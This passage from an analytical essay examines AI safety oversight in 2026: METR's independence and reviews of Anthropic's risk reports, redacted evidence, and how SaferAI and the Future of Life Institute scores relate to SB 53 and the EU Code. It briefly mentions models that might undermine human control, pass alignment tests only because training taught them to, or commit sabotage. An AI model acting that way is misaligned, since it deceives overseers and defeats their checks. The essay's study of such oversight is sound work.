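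METR would probably have rejected Anthropic's conclusion if it had only had the report to go on. It accepted the conclusion because of later evidence, including its own tests of the model and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any key field. Anthropic's section would count as "present" on a checklist because it contained an assessment and a result, but a reader would have to examine the reasoning to see that the result did not follow from the evidence given.

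#### How independent METR is

Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is too close to Anthropic, too small, and dependent on access that the company can revoke. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have "strong social ties to employees of AI companies" and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges points out that an accountant with comparable ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit.

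Despite these weaknesses, METR's published findings don't suggest that it is a captive reviewer. It has called one Anthropic report far from adequate and found the evidence in another insufficient. The larger problem may be how much of its work the public can check.

Anthropic improved the terms in October. It gave six METR staff company hardware, workspace, and nearly the same access to internal tools and systems as its own risk assessment team. It also gave up any veto over the publication of their risk analysis, according to 春夏冬's Japanese news report *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (2026).

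But Anthropic can still remove confidential facts. METR could freely state its main conclusions about risk in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published alongside the November review, though Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR listed the kinds of evidence it could not discuss.

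This concern is reasonable, since publishing a method for speeding up AI research could increase risk. But outsiders must still rely on METR's judgement. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that such judgement is a poor basis for safety standards because the field has no settled way to measure whether a model might try to undermine human control. For instance, good results on alignment tests may show only that the model learned during training to do well on those tests. Other researchers cannot help settle which methods work if they cannot examine the evidence.

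For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot assessment of the risks from misaligned AI agents inside the four companies. The assessment examined what the companies were doing and did not score their compliance documents.

### Why a low score does not prove a breach

SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a framework covering specified topics and to follow it. SaferAI and the Future of Life Institute mostly assess how good the framework is. The table compares some of their criticisms with what the two regimes require.

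| Criticism | Under SB 53 | Under the Code |
|---|---|---|
| No executive risk officer | The company must describe its governance but can choose its own structure | The company must set out who is responsible for what |
| Thresholds without numbers | Thresholds are required, but numbers are not | Tiers must be measurable |
| No stated limit on acceptable risk | Not required | The company must set criteria for accepting risk |
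| No independent audit | Not required, but the company must describe its use of third parties | The company must justify using no outside evaluators of its models |
| No process for finding unknown risks | Not one of the ten topics | The company must search for other systemic risks before release |

The same low score can therefore mean different things in California and Europe. Lacking a process for finding unknown risks probably doesn't violate SB 53, but it may fall short of the Code. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that their criteria resemble some of the Code's provisions and suggest that future work could match the two, which would make the scores more useful to regulators.

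Even under the Code, a public score is only limited evidence of compliance, because the AI Office may have a fuller document than the public does. In the clearest example, the Future of Life Institute gave Mistral an F for safety frameworks and urged it to publish one. As a signatory, Mistral could have received the same grade even if it had filed a complete framework with the AI Office but published nothing.

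A high score does not prove compliance either. Suppose one company promises 12 audits a year and carries out 10, while another promises audits "as appropriate" and carries out two. The first would score better with SaferAI even though it broke its framework and the second might have complied. Stelling and colleagues recognise that detailed commitments may expose companies to liability, but see this as part of the accountability that frameworks are supposed to provide. They also note that it is still legally unclear what counts as violating a framework under SB 53.

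The law may not apply to some low-scoring companies. Cohere, for example, came last in the study but may not be a large frontier developer.

The Midas Project's complaints against OpenAI are closer to a direct test of SB 53, because they compare the company's conduct with specific lines in its frameworks, but they cover only a few releases by one company. Other work looks mainly at the rules themselves. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier*, published on 22 October 2026, discusses the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois. The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* examines how California should put its law into practice.

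The American Enterprise Institute's report calls mandatory transparency the right starting point, because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. That is a good reason not to turn all 65 of SaferAI's criteria into legal requirements. But even with transparency, outsiders can hold a company to its commitments only if the commitments are clear, and SaferAI found that many were not. A law could satisfy both positions by letting companies choose their safeguards but requiring them to describe them precisely.

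### Where the assessors agree and differ

SaferAI and the Future of Life Institute both ranked Anthropic's framework first and OpenAI's second, and placed xAI's below Google's and Meta's. Both want clearer thresholds, more independent checks and named people who can stop a release. Both found that companies had weakened earlier commitments. The institute singled out promises to pause development, which it said Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had diluted or abandoned.

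This agreement is less independent than it looks, because the institute's four indicators for frameworks have the same names as SaferAI's four dimensions, so the two were looking for similar things. But they judged different versions of several documents and used different scoring methods.

SaferAI and the institute disagree about Google and Meta. SaferAI put Meta slightly ahead, at 21% to 20%, while the institute gave Google a C and Meta a C-. Stelling and colleagues explain that Meta's older framework made more explicit commitments on modelling threats and monitoring models after release, whereas Google's relied more on phrases such as "if deemed necessary". They add that other assessments, including the institute's, also count evidence such as safety research and model cards. A difference of one percentage point is too small to matter when the scoring involves so much judgement.

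METR and the institute also reached seemingly different conclusions about Anthropic because they were answering different questions. METR concluded that the company's current models probably did not pose a catastrophic risk. The institute gave Anthropic a C+ for how responsibly it behaved across many areas. A company can be badly prepared for stronger models even if its current ones are too limited to pose much immediate danger, and METR's October review suggests that this may be Anthropic's position.

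### How companies have replied

Anthropic has responded to METR partly by revising its reports. In March, METR (2026) reviewed an unredacted version of the company's report on sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, then a revised version dated 3 March. It expected the public report to change in the same way, and it expected similar changes after its May review of the section on automated research. In both cases, METR kept its review of the original version public, so readers can still see its original criticisms.

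Five of the nine companies in the summer index answered the Future of Life Institute's survey: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai. Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not. The survey covered matters that public documents often omit, including internal deployments and whistleblowing, so the institute had less evidence about the four companies that did not respond. Three of those four received an F overall.

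In October, Nathan Calvin of Encode criticised Anthropic's FCF as a weaker alternative to its RSP, with "no binding provisions whatsoever on internal deployments". According to *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied publicly and defended both the FCF and the changes to the RSP as necessary for flexibility. Amodei also said that Anthropic had argued for a stronger version of SB 53 than the one California passed.

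Internal use is one of the ten topics SB 53 requires developers to cover. If Calvin is right, Anthropic may have described its approach to internal use without promising anything specific. Flexibility is a fair reason not to commit to particular safeguards in a legal document, since the best ones may change within months, but it is a weaker reason not to promise a basic step such as assessing a model before staff use it widely.
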